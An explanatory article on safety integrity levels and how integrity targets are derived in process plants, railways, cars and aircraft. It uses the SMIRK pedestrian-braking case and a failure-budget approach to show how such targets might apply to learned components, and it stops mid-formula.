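# Safety integrity levels and how integrity targets are assigned to learned components

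## What an integrity level is and why learned components are hard to rate

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade for how dependable a safety function has to be. The scale comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and runs from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Process plants and railways use these four levels, while cars and aircraft have their own lettered scales. Engineers estimate the risk a machine would pose without the safety function, using methods that vary by industry, and the gap between that risk and a tolerable one determines the level. The level belongs to the whole function. Applying IEC 61508 to a part of it, such as a sensor or a program, does not yield a final SIL for that part, according to a note in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related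 systems*, the British draft of the standard's next edition.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian emergency braking system, SMIRK, which they built for a car in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead. When it detects one that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained on example images to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car automatically brakes at full force. Both networks are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that somebody wrote.

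A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, failing to brake for a person ahead (a missed pedestrian) and braking hard when nobody is there (ghost braking). They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake in that case, whereas a driver cannot counteract ghost braking. The safety function is the action that keeps the system safe, or brings it to a safe state, when a hazard threatens. Here, it is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

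*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts the definition of failure from an international engineering vocabulary, under which a system fails when it loses the ability to perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. People can be harmed without any failure in this sense. In two of the 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian because the person had started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

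### Random and systematic failure

Engineers classify failures as random or systematic, depending on their cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance in the hardware, such as when a relay's contacts weld together or radiation upsets a chip. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a laboratory can test a thousand similar ones and work out a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation removes it. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time.

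The distinction between random and systematic failures was easy to apply to relays. A modest relay circuit has so few states that an engineer can check its design on paper, and the failures that remain after a good check come mostly from wear, which has a measurable rate. Functional safety therefore focused on random hardware failures until programmable systems arrived, then shifted towards systematic failures as software took over safety functions. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an identical Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes this history.

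Software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a faulty program and every copy of it fail in the same way every time. These failures can still look random from outside because the conditions that trigger them occur irregularly. One could count how often those conditions occur and call the result a failure rate, but Khlaaf considers this technically infeasible and a distraction from the design faults that cause the failures. Safety engineers have disagreed for decades about whether numerical targets apply to software at all.

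### The four bands

IEC 61508 defines the levels numerically, using one of two measures depending on how often a function has to act. For a function that acts once a year or less, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor, the standard uses the PFD, the probability that the function fails when called on. This is called low-demand mode. A function that acts more often, or all the time, works in high-demand or continuous mode, and the standard uses the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

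| Level | PFD | Time between failures at one demand a year | PFH | Time between dangerous failures in continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 years | 0.00001 to 0.000001 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 years | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 years | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
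| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

In continuous running, a SIL 1 function might fail dangerously once in the life of a plant. The interval between dangerous failures is centuries at SIL 2, millennia at SIL 3, and longer than recorded history at SIL 4. The two columns of years nearly agree because a year has 8,760 hours, which is close to 10,000. They are still different measures, and converting a PFD to years requires a demand rate.

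The figures are averages over many units, so 11,400 years is not how long any one device is expected to run. With enough units, even a strict band allows regular failures. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate a million hours daily. At one dangerous failure per ten million hours, the least strict rate in SIL 3, one of those cars fails about every ten days.

Emergency braking has features of both modes. An attentive driver may go years without needing it, so a missed pedestrian looks like a failure on demand. Ghost braking can happen in any hour of driving, so an hourly rate suits it better.

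### What differs in a learned component

The programmer of a shutdown routine can work from a document that states the required output for every combination of inputs that matters, but no such document exists for recognising a pedestrian. SMIRK's detector has to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios", and nobody knows how to restate that as a rule about the 360,000 pixels of a camera image. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training examples as the component's specification. That specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that the component interpolates sensibly between the examples.

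SMIRK illustrates the gap clearly. Its simulator offers eight human figures, and Borg and colleagues trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual dress. For the independent verification they used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The detector found these too in the great majority of images, which is encouraging, but the result covers only three more figures on an empty country road in clear daylight. When the detector does miss someone, there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can add images and retrain the network, but that may alter any of its about 7.5 million parameters and change answers that used to be right.

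Learned components also make errors when every part is working. On the verification data, SMIRK's detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 images (0.18%) within 50 metres, although the camera was sound and the code ran as written. The requirements allowed misses in up to 7% of images at that range. A programmer would treat it as a bug if a hand-written routine dropped a known share of its valid inputs, but such misses are normal in a detector that meets its requirements. The National Academies committee attributes these errors to incomplete sensing, as when one object hides another, and to the statistical nature of the components themselves. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any malfunction, because a car can satisfy the rules on malfunctions and still detect its surroundings too poorly to be safe.

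Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. When Borg and colleagues switched on the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23 in about 158,000 images, but the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to about 3.2%. The change made needless braking less likely but missed pedestrians more likely. Shutting down a reactor needlessly costs money but is usually safe, whereas a car that stops suddenly for no reason may kill someone.

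A learned component's error rate depends heavily on its inputs. When Borg and colleagues broke their results down by type of image, they found that the detector alone missed 165 of 1,031 pedestrians, or 16%, in images where the edge of the frame cut off part of the person. The whole close-range set also had 165 misses, so every close-range miss seems to have been of a person partly out of view. Such images made up about 1% of the set. If they made up 10%, as they might on a street where people step off the kerb just in front of the car, the overall miss rate would rise to about 1.6% with no change to the detector.

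A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and situations it meets in use. A distribution shift is a difference between that profile and the data used for training or testing. It can arise because training data leave out conditions that occur on the road, or because simulated images differ from real ones. Cases that were rare in training may also become common in use. The error rate then rises, because training tends to lower the average error by allowing worse performance on rare cases. The National Academies committee mentions medical imaging systems that are trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

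How often a conventional part fails also depends on the conditions it operates in. A relay fails sooner in heat, and a program with a fault fails more often where the triggering input is common. But an engineer can list the conditions that age a relay and measure each of them. No one has such a list for a learned detector, and the inputs that make it fail can look ordinary to a person.

The dependence on inputs also casts doubt on the measured rates. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, note that the usual margin of error around a test result assumes a random sample of the images the system will process. Test sets are rarely random samples, because their makers choose the classes and fill them from search engines or with their own photographs. They cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though other researchers had assembled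 these by the same process as the originals. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluation on withheld test images has little statistical foundation. This is perhaps too sweeping. They also accept that a hospital that keeps every X-ray for a year has something close to a random sample of its own images, though the maker of a new car system has no such archive.

Even at face value, the error rates are high. Goldman and Tsotsos compared the SIL figures with the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which left the right answer out of their top five guesses about once in 100 images. A hundredfold improvement would still leave one error in 10,000. SMIRK's 0.18% would fall in the SIL 2 band if it were a PFD, but a PFD is measured per demand, and a single image is not a demand. The camera delivers ten images a second, so 0.18% comes to about 64 missed images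 for every hour in which a pedestrian is in view, more than six million times the highest hourly failure rate that SIL 1 allows. That comparison overstates the problem, because the next image follows a tenth of a second later and one missed image need not mean a missed pedestrian. Converting errors per image into failures per hour depends on how misses cluster and how often pedestrians appear. Still, the gap is large enough that the National Academies committee found current learned components short of safety-critical standards, which it blamed on their reliance on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

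The errors of a learned component do not fit neatly into either kind of failure, random or systematic. Khlaaf calls the behaviour of such models non-deterministic. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a more exact description for a fixed network like SMIRK's detector, saying that the model is often deterministic but its output seems probabilistic in a very complex environment. A miss is by definition a systematic failure, because the same image will produce it again. Yet people can count how often misses occur, as they do with relay failures, and engineers cannot remove them by finding and correcting a fault.

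The standards have only begun to adjust. The same Bureau of Indian Standards text sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no sufficient methods were known when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models probably belong to class II or III. Voting on a third edition of the first part of IEC 61508, which replaces the 2010 text, closed on 13 November 2026, and the summary of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes. Under the draft scope that BSI published, the standard covers class I software, and class II software in combination with the extra requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the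 draft applies the SIL concept only to the hardware that runs the software, so a neural network without a SIL could run on a processor that has one.

Engineers and standards writers have responded to the difficulty of rating learned components in four ways. Some treat the level as a maximum failure rate to be divided among components, including the learned one. Others treat it as a requirement for careful development, with no failure rate attached. A third group would give the learned component little or no integrity rating and rely on the conventional components around it. A fourth would set a target accident rate for the whole system.

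## How levels are derived for plants, trains, cars and aircraft

All four responses rely on a level already assigned to the function in which the learned component works. Each industry assigns levels differently. Plant engineers start from how often a dangerous event would occur, and rail engineers from how often a hazard is allowed to occur. Car engineers rate a driving situation, and aircraft engineers look at the worst effect a failure could have on the flight.

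### Required risk reduction in process plants

In a process plant, engineers express both the risk without the safety function and the tolerable risk as yearly frequencies of a dangerous event, such as a vessel bursting when its ordinary controls fail. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, call the gap between these frequencies the "necessary risk reduction".

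Suppose the pressure in a vessel would exceed its limit 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and the owner tolerates a rupture 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A shutdown function must then stop all but one in 2,000 of these events:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without the function = 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005

The required PFD lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the function needs SIL 3. If the owner tolerated a rupture once in 1,000 years, the required PFD would be 0.005 and the function would need only SIL 2. The tolerable frequency therefore matters as much as anything the engineers measure, and it comes from regulators, industry guidelines and negotiation between the parties.

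Dividing the tolerable rate of dangerous failures by the equipment's own rate works only when demands on the safety function are rare. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill (2000) does this for equipment that fails dangerously once in 100 hours, with a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours. He reads the result, one in ten million, as an hourly rate and arrives at SIL 2. But the result is a probability of failure per demand. If the safety function fails unnoticed and the next demand comes within about 100 hours, nearly every such failure leads to the hazard. The function's own failure rate then has to be about as low as the tolerable rate, one in a billion hours, which is the strict end of SIL 4.

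### Crediting other safeguards first

Most plants have several safeguards, so a new safety function only has to provide the risk reduction that the others don't. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is used to calculate how much that is. If the vessel also has a relief valve that fails one time in 100, the 0.2 events a year fall to 0.002, and the shutdown function needs a PFD of only 0.05, which is SIL 1.

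Lundteigen and Rausand give a fuller example, in which a machine's rotor spins too fast and breaks its casing, killing people nearby. For each of three possible causes, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that each safeguard or favourable circumstance fails to prevent a death.

| Cause | Times a year | Control system fails to correct it | Someone is nearby | Fragments hit them | Deaths expected a year |
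|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Loss of load | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Clutch failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The results add up to 0.0021 events a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, so a new safety function needs a PFD of about 0.005, which is SIL 2. Without credit for the safeguards and circumstances, the three causes would add up to 1.2 events a year, and the required PFD would be beyond SIL 4. The analyst credits a safeguard only if it is independent of the cause, so the control system gets a 1 in the first row, where its own failure is the cause.

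Analysts often make mistakes in layers of protection analysis. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that British fuel-storage operators submitted after the explosion at the Buncefield depot. All 15 covered the same hazard, an overfilled tank of petrol or a similar liquid. The estimated frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from about 0.0002 to 11.8 a year, a factor of 50,000. The sites had different equipment and delivery patterns, and the review used only the submitted documents, but the sites themselves are unlikely to have differed by that much. Many analysts had copied figures from a standard without justifying them for their own site. Some counted low staffing twice, first as a reason why nobody would be near the tank and then as a reason why nobody would die. Only one of the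 15 analyses tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

The resulting levels look much more uniform. Eleven analyses set a target of SIL 2, one set SIL 1, and three found no need for a SIL. But Chambers and colleagues also list the PFD each new function would need, and only two of the eleven SIL 2 targets match it. By the analyses' own calculations, eight of the other functions needed less than SIL 2 and one needed SIL 3. Most of the consultants seem to have rounded up, which the reviewers thought was a good position given the state of the data. IEC's technical report on the logic of these methods, *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), accepts that other considerations can override the calculation, often for good reasons.

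### The risk graph

LOPA takes time, and a large plant may have many safety functions to rate. The risk graph is a quicker method, a branching diagram in which the assessor answers four questions to arrive at a level. *On the use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* (2014) recommends it as a possible first screening before LOPA, but notes that many assessors still use it alone. The classes below follow an example in IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, as presented by Lundteigen and Rausand.

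| Parameter | Classes |
|---|---|
| Consequence (C) | C-A: minor injury; C-B: 0.01 to 0.1 deaths; C-C: 0.1 to 1 death; C-D: more than 1 death |
| Time at risk (F) | F-A: people are in the danger zone less than 10% of the time; F-B: more than 10% |
| Chance of avoidance (P) | P-A: people have a warning, a means of escape and enough time; P-B: they lack at least one of these |
| Demand rate (W) | W1 to W3, each about ten times as frequent as the one before |

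The most severe row of the graph applies to an event that would kill more than one person (C-D), in an area where people work most of the day (F-B) and from which they could not escape in time (P-B). In the standard layout, that row gives SIL 3 if demands are rare (W1), SIL 4 if they are moderately frequent (W2), and b if they are frequent (W3). The letter b means that a single safety function is not enough.

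These entries assume a certain tolerable risk, which may not be the one the company or its regulator has chosen. The company therefore has to calibrate the graph by calculating each cell:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (F × P × W)

In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, the company tolerates an event of this severity once in a million years. People are always present and cannot escape, so F and P are both 1. The company has set the top of the W2 class at 0.1 demands a year, so the required PFD is 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.00001, which Lundteigen and Rausand place beyond SIL 4. The cell marked SIL 4 in the standard layout should therefore be marked b. A company that used the uncalibrated graph would have installed one safety function when its own criterion required more.

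Even a calibrated graph is sensitive to small differences in judgement. Suppose people are in the area 9% of the time and have a 30% chance of failing to escape. F is then 0.1 and P is 0.3, the required PFD is about 0.0003, and the function needs SIL 3. If another assessor estimates that people are there 11% of the time, F rises from 0.1 to 1 and the function needs SIL 4.

In *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, Baybutt objects to this kind of choice because assessors are more likely to disagree when there are only two classes and no middle option. For the avoidance parameter, they must also weigh five things at once, from how quickly the event develops to past experience with similar plants. Some of these overlap with other parameters, so an assessor may take credit for the same factor twice. The frequency of the initial fault and the reliability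 of the other safeguards vary far more than anything else in the graph, yet they are combined in a single parameter, W. Baybutt argues from the definitions and reports no trial in which assessors rated the same plant, but the arithmetic supports his argument. His own version has six classes for the initiating cause, and the assessor uses a table to find the class for each type of failure.

Lundteigen and Rausand also note that when an analyst multiplies out the values behind each path, a path that leads to a higher level can represent a less severe event than one that leads to a lower level. IEC presents the methods in the new edition of its standard as simplified illustrations, not as a definitive account.

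### Trains: from tolerable hazard rate to SIL

On the railway, the calculation starts from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a given hazard may occur. In *Railway applications* (2001), a report from the European standards body CENELEC, the railway authority sets this rate for each hazard. The supplier then works out which functions could cause the hazard and gives each a share of the rate. That share determines the function's SIL, using the hourly bands from IEC 61508.

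A function can need a higher SIL when another function can cause the same hazard, because the two share the tolerable rate. Suppose an authority tolerates the doors of a moving train opening once in 100 million hours. If one function controlled the doors, that rate would fall in SIL 3, at the strict end of the band. Now suppose two functions could each cause the hazard alone, one that releases the doors and another that detects whether the train has stopped. With equal shares, each may fail once in 200 million hours, which is SIL 4.

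The European Union has set the maximum failure rate for some hazards. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) explains two of these limits, which apply to technical functions whose failure could lead directly to a fatal accident. If the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, the function may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. If it would affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. The railway standards match the first rate with SIL 4 and the second with SIL 2.

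The targets apply only when a company chooses to estimate the risk explicitly. It can instead follow a recognised code of practice or show that the new system is comparable to one already in service (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). Different projects may give similar functions different levels. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and speed control have SIL 4, while door management has SIL 3 (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). However, a worked example in Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022) puts a train's door interlock at SIL 4.

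Abbott Risk Consulting warns engineers to read the rail table in one direction only, from the rate to the SIL. The SIL determines how carefully developers must guard against systematic failures, whose frequency cannot be measured, according to the rail standards. The numerical target covers only random failures, so developing a function to SIL 4 methods does not show that it fails less than once in 100 million hours. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019) calls the relationship between SILs and failure rates equivocal, because the standards do not quantify systematic failures but still include a table that matches failure rates with SILs. If a customer specifies only a SIL, Abbott Risk Consulting recommends demonstrating the strictest rate in its band, such as one failure in ten million hours for SIL 2.

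*EN 50126-2:2017*, the current rail standard on deriving levels, reserves SILs for electronic functions, so a train driver cannot have one. But an automated function that takes over part of the driver's job needs one.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A hazard that needs no ASIL gets the rating QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, sets out the procedure. Engineers describe what the system should do, list the ways it could malfunction, and imagine each malfunction in different driving situations. If a combination could hurt someone, they give it three ratings:

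- Severity runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening injuries that the person may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for a situation with a very low probability, to E4, for a common one.
- Controllability runs from C1, when drivers can simply avoid the harm, to C3, when this is difficult or impossible.

Each scale also has a zero class, and a zero on any of them means QM. The table below lists the other 36 combinations, following *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020).

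| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

The level can be found without the table by adding the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Only one combination gives D, and half give QM. Adding the digits is a rough way of multiplying, because it treats each step on a scale as making the risk several times larger.

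Exposure rates how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would do harm, not how often the malfunction occurs. Driving with another car close behind is common, so it rates E4 however reliable the brakes are. Exposure has to exclude the malfunction's frequency because the level determines how rare the malfunction must be.

SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system that Borg and colleagues built, has two hazards, which are given illustrative ratings here. Ghost braking on a busy road might cause a rear-end collision with serious but survivable injuries (S2). Having a car close behind is common (E4), and the driver cannot counteract full braking (C3). The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. A missed pedestrian may die (S3), but people seldom step out in front of any one car (E2), and most drivers would brake for themselves (C2). The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. The deadlier hazard has the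 lower level because the situation is rarer and the driver can still act, though the second reason does not apply to a car without a driver.

Assessors can disagree about these ratings. One thinking of city streets might well choose E3 for the pedestrian, which would raise ASIL A to ASIL B. Standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association, list suggested exposure classes for many driving situations, which somewhat limits the assessor's choice.

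An ASIL also sets a limit on random hardware failures. Schildbach gives this limit as one failure per 100 million hours for ASIL D and one per 10 million hours for both B and C. Since B and C share a rate, they must differ in the standard's other requirements.

### Aircraft: from failure condition to assurance level

Aircraft engineers begin with failure conditions, meaning the effects that failures could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The conditions fall into five categories, and each category leads both to a target rate and to a design assurance level, or DAL. The letters run the opposite way from those used for cars, with A the most demanding. Lohn gives these approximate rates:

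| Failure condition | Approximate target rate | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One in a billion hours | A |
| Hazardous | One in ten million hours | B |
| Major | One in 100,000 hours | C |
| Minor | One in 1,000 hours | D |
| No effect | None | E |

Fly-by-wire computers turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers would class a failure that left the crew unable to steer as catastrophic, so it may happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and the software whose errors could cause it needs DAL A. If another fault in the same system only made the aircraft noticeably harder to fly, the condition might be major, and the software behind it would need DAL C. Controllability has no separate rating because engineers already consider what the crew can still do when they judge a failure's effect.

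Delseny and colleagues describe how engineers apply these requirements to a component. The European airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, CS-25, refer engineers to two recommended-practice documents, ARP4754A and ARP4761, for analysing the aircraft and its systems. Software developers then follow DO-178C, and hardware developers DO-254. The rate applies to the failure condition. DO-178C does not require developers to show that the software itself fails less than once in a billion hours, on the grounds that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified as that of a hardware failure can.

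### Comparing the schemes

| | Process plants | Railways | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Frequency of a dangerous event without the function | Tolerable rate of a hazard | Malfunction in a driving situation | Effect of a failure on the aircraft |
| How engineers reach the level | Division, LOPA or risk graph | Share of the tolerable rate | Sum of three ratings | Severity category |
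| Levels, lowest to highest | SIL 1 to 4 | SIL 1 to 4 | ASIL A to D, with QM below | DAL E to A |
| Hourly rate at the highest level | One in 100 million to one in a billion | One in 100 million to one in a billion | One in 100 million | One in a billion |
| Failures that the rate covers | Dangerous failures of the function | Random failures only | Random hardware failures only | All causes of the failure condition |
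| What the level attaches to | Safety function | Safety function | Safety goal | Function, then its software and hardware |

Levels that look equal in this table are not equivalent. The letter C stands for about one failure in ten million hours in a car and one in 100,000 in an aircraft, a hundredfold difference. Even where the hourly rates agree, they may cover different failures or rest on different assumptions about the surroundings. An ASIL already takes into account the driver's ability to avoid harm, and a plant's SIL covers only the risk reduction still needed after relief valves and alarms are credited. A "level 3" rating therefore means little unless the supplier names the standard. Redmill made the same complaint in 2000, when one standard derived integrity levels from the required risk reduction, another from the driver's loss of control, and a third from a mixture of severity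 and failure probability.

Railways routinely use SIL 4, the highest level, for signalling. In most other industries, according to Abbott Risk Consulting, a protection system that needed SIL 4 would be unacceptable, and engineers would redesign the process to create less risk. A refinery can keep its control and protection systems separate, so that each reduces what is required of the other. Railways often combine the two in a single system, which then has to meet the whole requirement alone.

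### From a function to its components

Because a SIL belongs to a function, Abbott Risk Consulting advises engineers to say that a product can perform a SIL 2 function in a specific application, rather than call the product "SIL 2". The same door controller might be adequate on one train and dangerous on another that uses it differently.

Components inherit their levels from the goals or functions they serve. In a car, each safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake without cause", takes the level of the hazard it addresses. Engineers break the goal into requirements for the system's parts and assign these to specific hardware and software. As Schildbach explains, each requirement or component takes the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. In railways, a lower-level function likewise inherits, by default, the highest SIL among the functions it supports. Designers can sometimes reduce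 the inherited level by splitting a requirement across independent elements.

A program's level can also rise because it shares a processor with a more critical program. The standard requires developers to build both to the higher of their ASILs, because a fault in the less critical program might overwrite the other's memory or use up its processing time. Developers can avoid this by proving that the programs cannot interfere with each other, using protected areas of memory and a separate timer that checks whether each task runs on schedule. Schildbach expects this proof to be hard for automated vehicles, which tend to concentrate their software on a few central computers.

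The inheritance rules apply equally to learned components. SMIRK's pedestrian detector serves both safety goals, which have illustrative ratings of ASIL A and ASIL C. The whole network therefore inherits ASIL C, although only its false detections threaten the ASIL C goal. The second network, which rejects unfamiliar images, also inherits ASIL C. It reduced false detections but caused more missed pedestrians, which threaten the ASIL A goal. By the logic of the ASIL table, this is an improvement as long as an attentive driver is there to brake.

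On the railways, the inherited level has so far been a barrier to using AI in safety functions. A neural network that watches the track for obstacles would take on the level of the braking function that relies on it. But Delseny and colleagues report that EN 50128, the rail software standard of 2011, accepts AI only at SIL 0 and recommends against it at every higher level. SIL 0 covers tasks such as predicting defects and planning maintenance. Five years later, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write that the industry still uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

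## First view: a level is a failure budget that the learned component must share

Rail engineers already divide a tolerable hazard rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) extends this division by giving the learned component a share of the failures that a function's SIL allows. Braband works for the train and signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe works for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland.

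Proponents of this view begin with the hazard analysis. To derive a SIL, an engineer asks what happens when the controller gives a wrong command. The analysis treats the controller as a black box between sensors and actuators, so the answer is the same whether the box contains relays, a program or a neural network. A nursing robot that carries patients or a self-driving car would therefore need a SIL, while an assistance system that a human can always override normally would not.

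A learned component changes how the finished controller is assessed. IEC 61508 requires a predictable system. In a conventional controller, developers work carefully enough to make systematic failures negligible, and they keep random hardware failures below a numerical limit. Braband and Schäbe regard most machine learning as a form of statistics, much like fitting a line through points, so even a well-trained model has some probability of error. They would accept the model if its errors were statistically predictable, and they count those errors as random dangerous failures. The hardware and the model must therefore together stay within the limit that used to apply to the hardware alone.

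The budget does not replace careful development. An unsuitable model or unrepresentative training data would still be a systematic flaw, and analysing the model is the main part of Braband and Schäbe's assessment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes almost the same assessment, in which engineers analyse the model and then treat it as ordinary mathematics with probabilistic behaviour. However, that text has no step for deducting the model's errors from the budget.

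### A worked example with two classes

Braband and Schäbe illustrate the method with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number. To make this concrete, suppose the number comes from a sensor beside a machine. "Left" means that somebody is standing in the danger zone, and "right" means that the zone is empty. In each class the readings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The classifier answers "left" for any reading up to a boundary z and "right" for anything higher. The dangerous error is to answer "right" when somebody is there, and its probability is

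α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)

where m and σ describe the "left" readings and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Raising the boundary makes this error rarer, but the machine then stops more often for an empty zone.

Nobody knows the true mean and standard deviation, so the system estimates them from training examples. Braband and Schäbe calculate α from confidence bounds instead of the best estimates, using the highest mean and the largest standard deviation that are plausible given the data. Each of the two bounds has a small probability γ of being wrong, so they add 2γ to the error.

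At SIL 1 the function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and split the algorithm's share into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 2 × 0.0125. For SIL 4 they state the limit, 0.0001, and leave the rest as an exercise. The table uses the same split. Its last three rows apply their formulas to an illustrative sensor and show how many standard deviations above the average "left" reading the boundary must lie.

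| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget (PFD) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Hardware | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Algorithm | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Error probability α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
| Allowance for estimation, 2γ | 2 × 0.0125 | 2 × 0.0000125 |
| Boundary if the mean and spread are certain | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Boundary after 10,000 "left" examples | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Boundary after 100 "left" examples | 2.6 | 6.1 |

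From SIL 1 to SIL 4, every share shrinks a thousandfold, but the boundary only has to move about twice as far, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Moving the boundary farther causes more needless stops. Suppose the average "right" reading lies five standard deviations above the average "left" one, with the same spread. After 100 examples, the SIL 1 classifier would stop the machine needlessly less than 1% of the time when the zone is empty. The SIL 4 classifier would do so 87% of the time, and still 22% of the time after 10,000 examples.

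The SIL 4 column also depends almost entirely on the readings following the assumed bell curve. An α of 0.000025 is one reading in 40,000, so even 10,000 examples reveal very little about readings that far out. If one person in 1,000 gave an odd reading above the boundary, perhaps because of reflective clothing, the error would be 40 times its SIL 4 share. At SIL 1, the same readings would use only a twenty-fifth of the share.

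Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. To show what can go wrong, they use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics and the fitted line agree to two decimal places across all four. Yet one set follows a curve, another contains an outlier, and in a third a single extreme point determines the slope.

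A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody knows their distribution. Braband and Schäbe therefore pose a research challenge with two numbers per object. An engineer receives a set of points in a plane, already sorted into two classes, and can ask for more, up to a limit. The engineer knows only that the decision needs a certain SIL, and may use any classification method. The task is to find assumptions under which a safety argument would satisfy a standard such as IEC 61508, and to explain how to check them in practice.

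A neural network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the engineer still has to justify that the true dividing function is continuous and that the training points represent it. Braband and Schäbe conclude that if nobody can solve even this small problem, at least some kinds of AI algorithm should not be used in safety functions.

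### Limits borrowed from safety sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take their numbers from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machinery. A sensor's readings vary with its surroundings, as a learned component's outputs do, and the specification limits how often a reading may be dangerously wrong. The condition is

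P > 1 − L ÷ D

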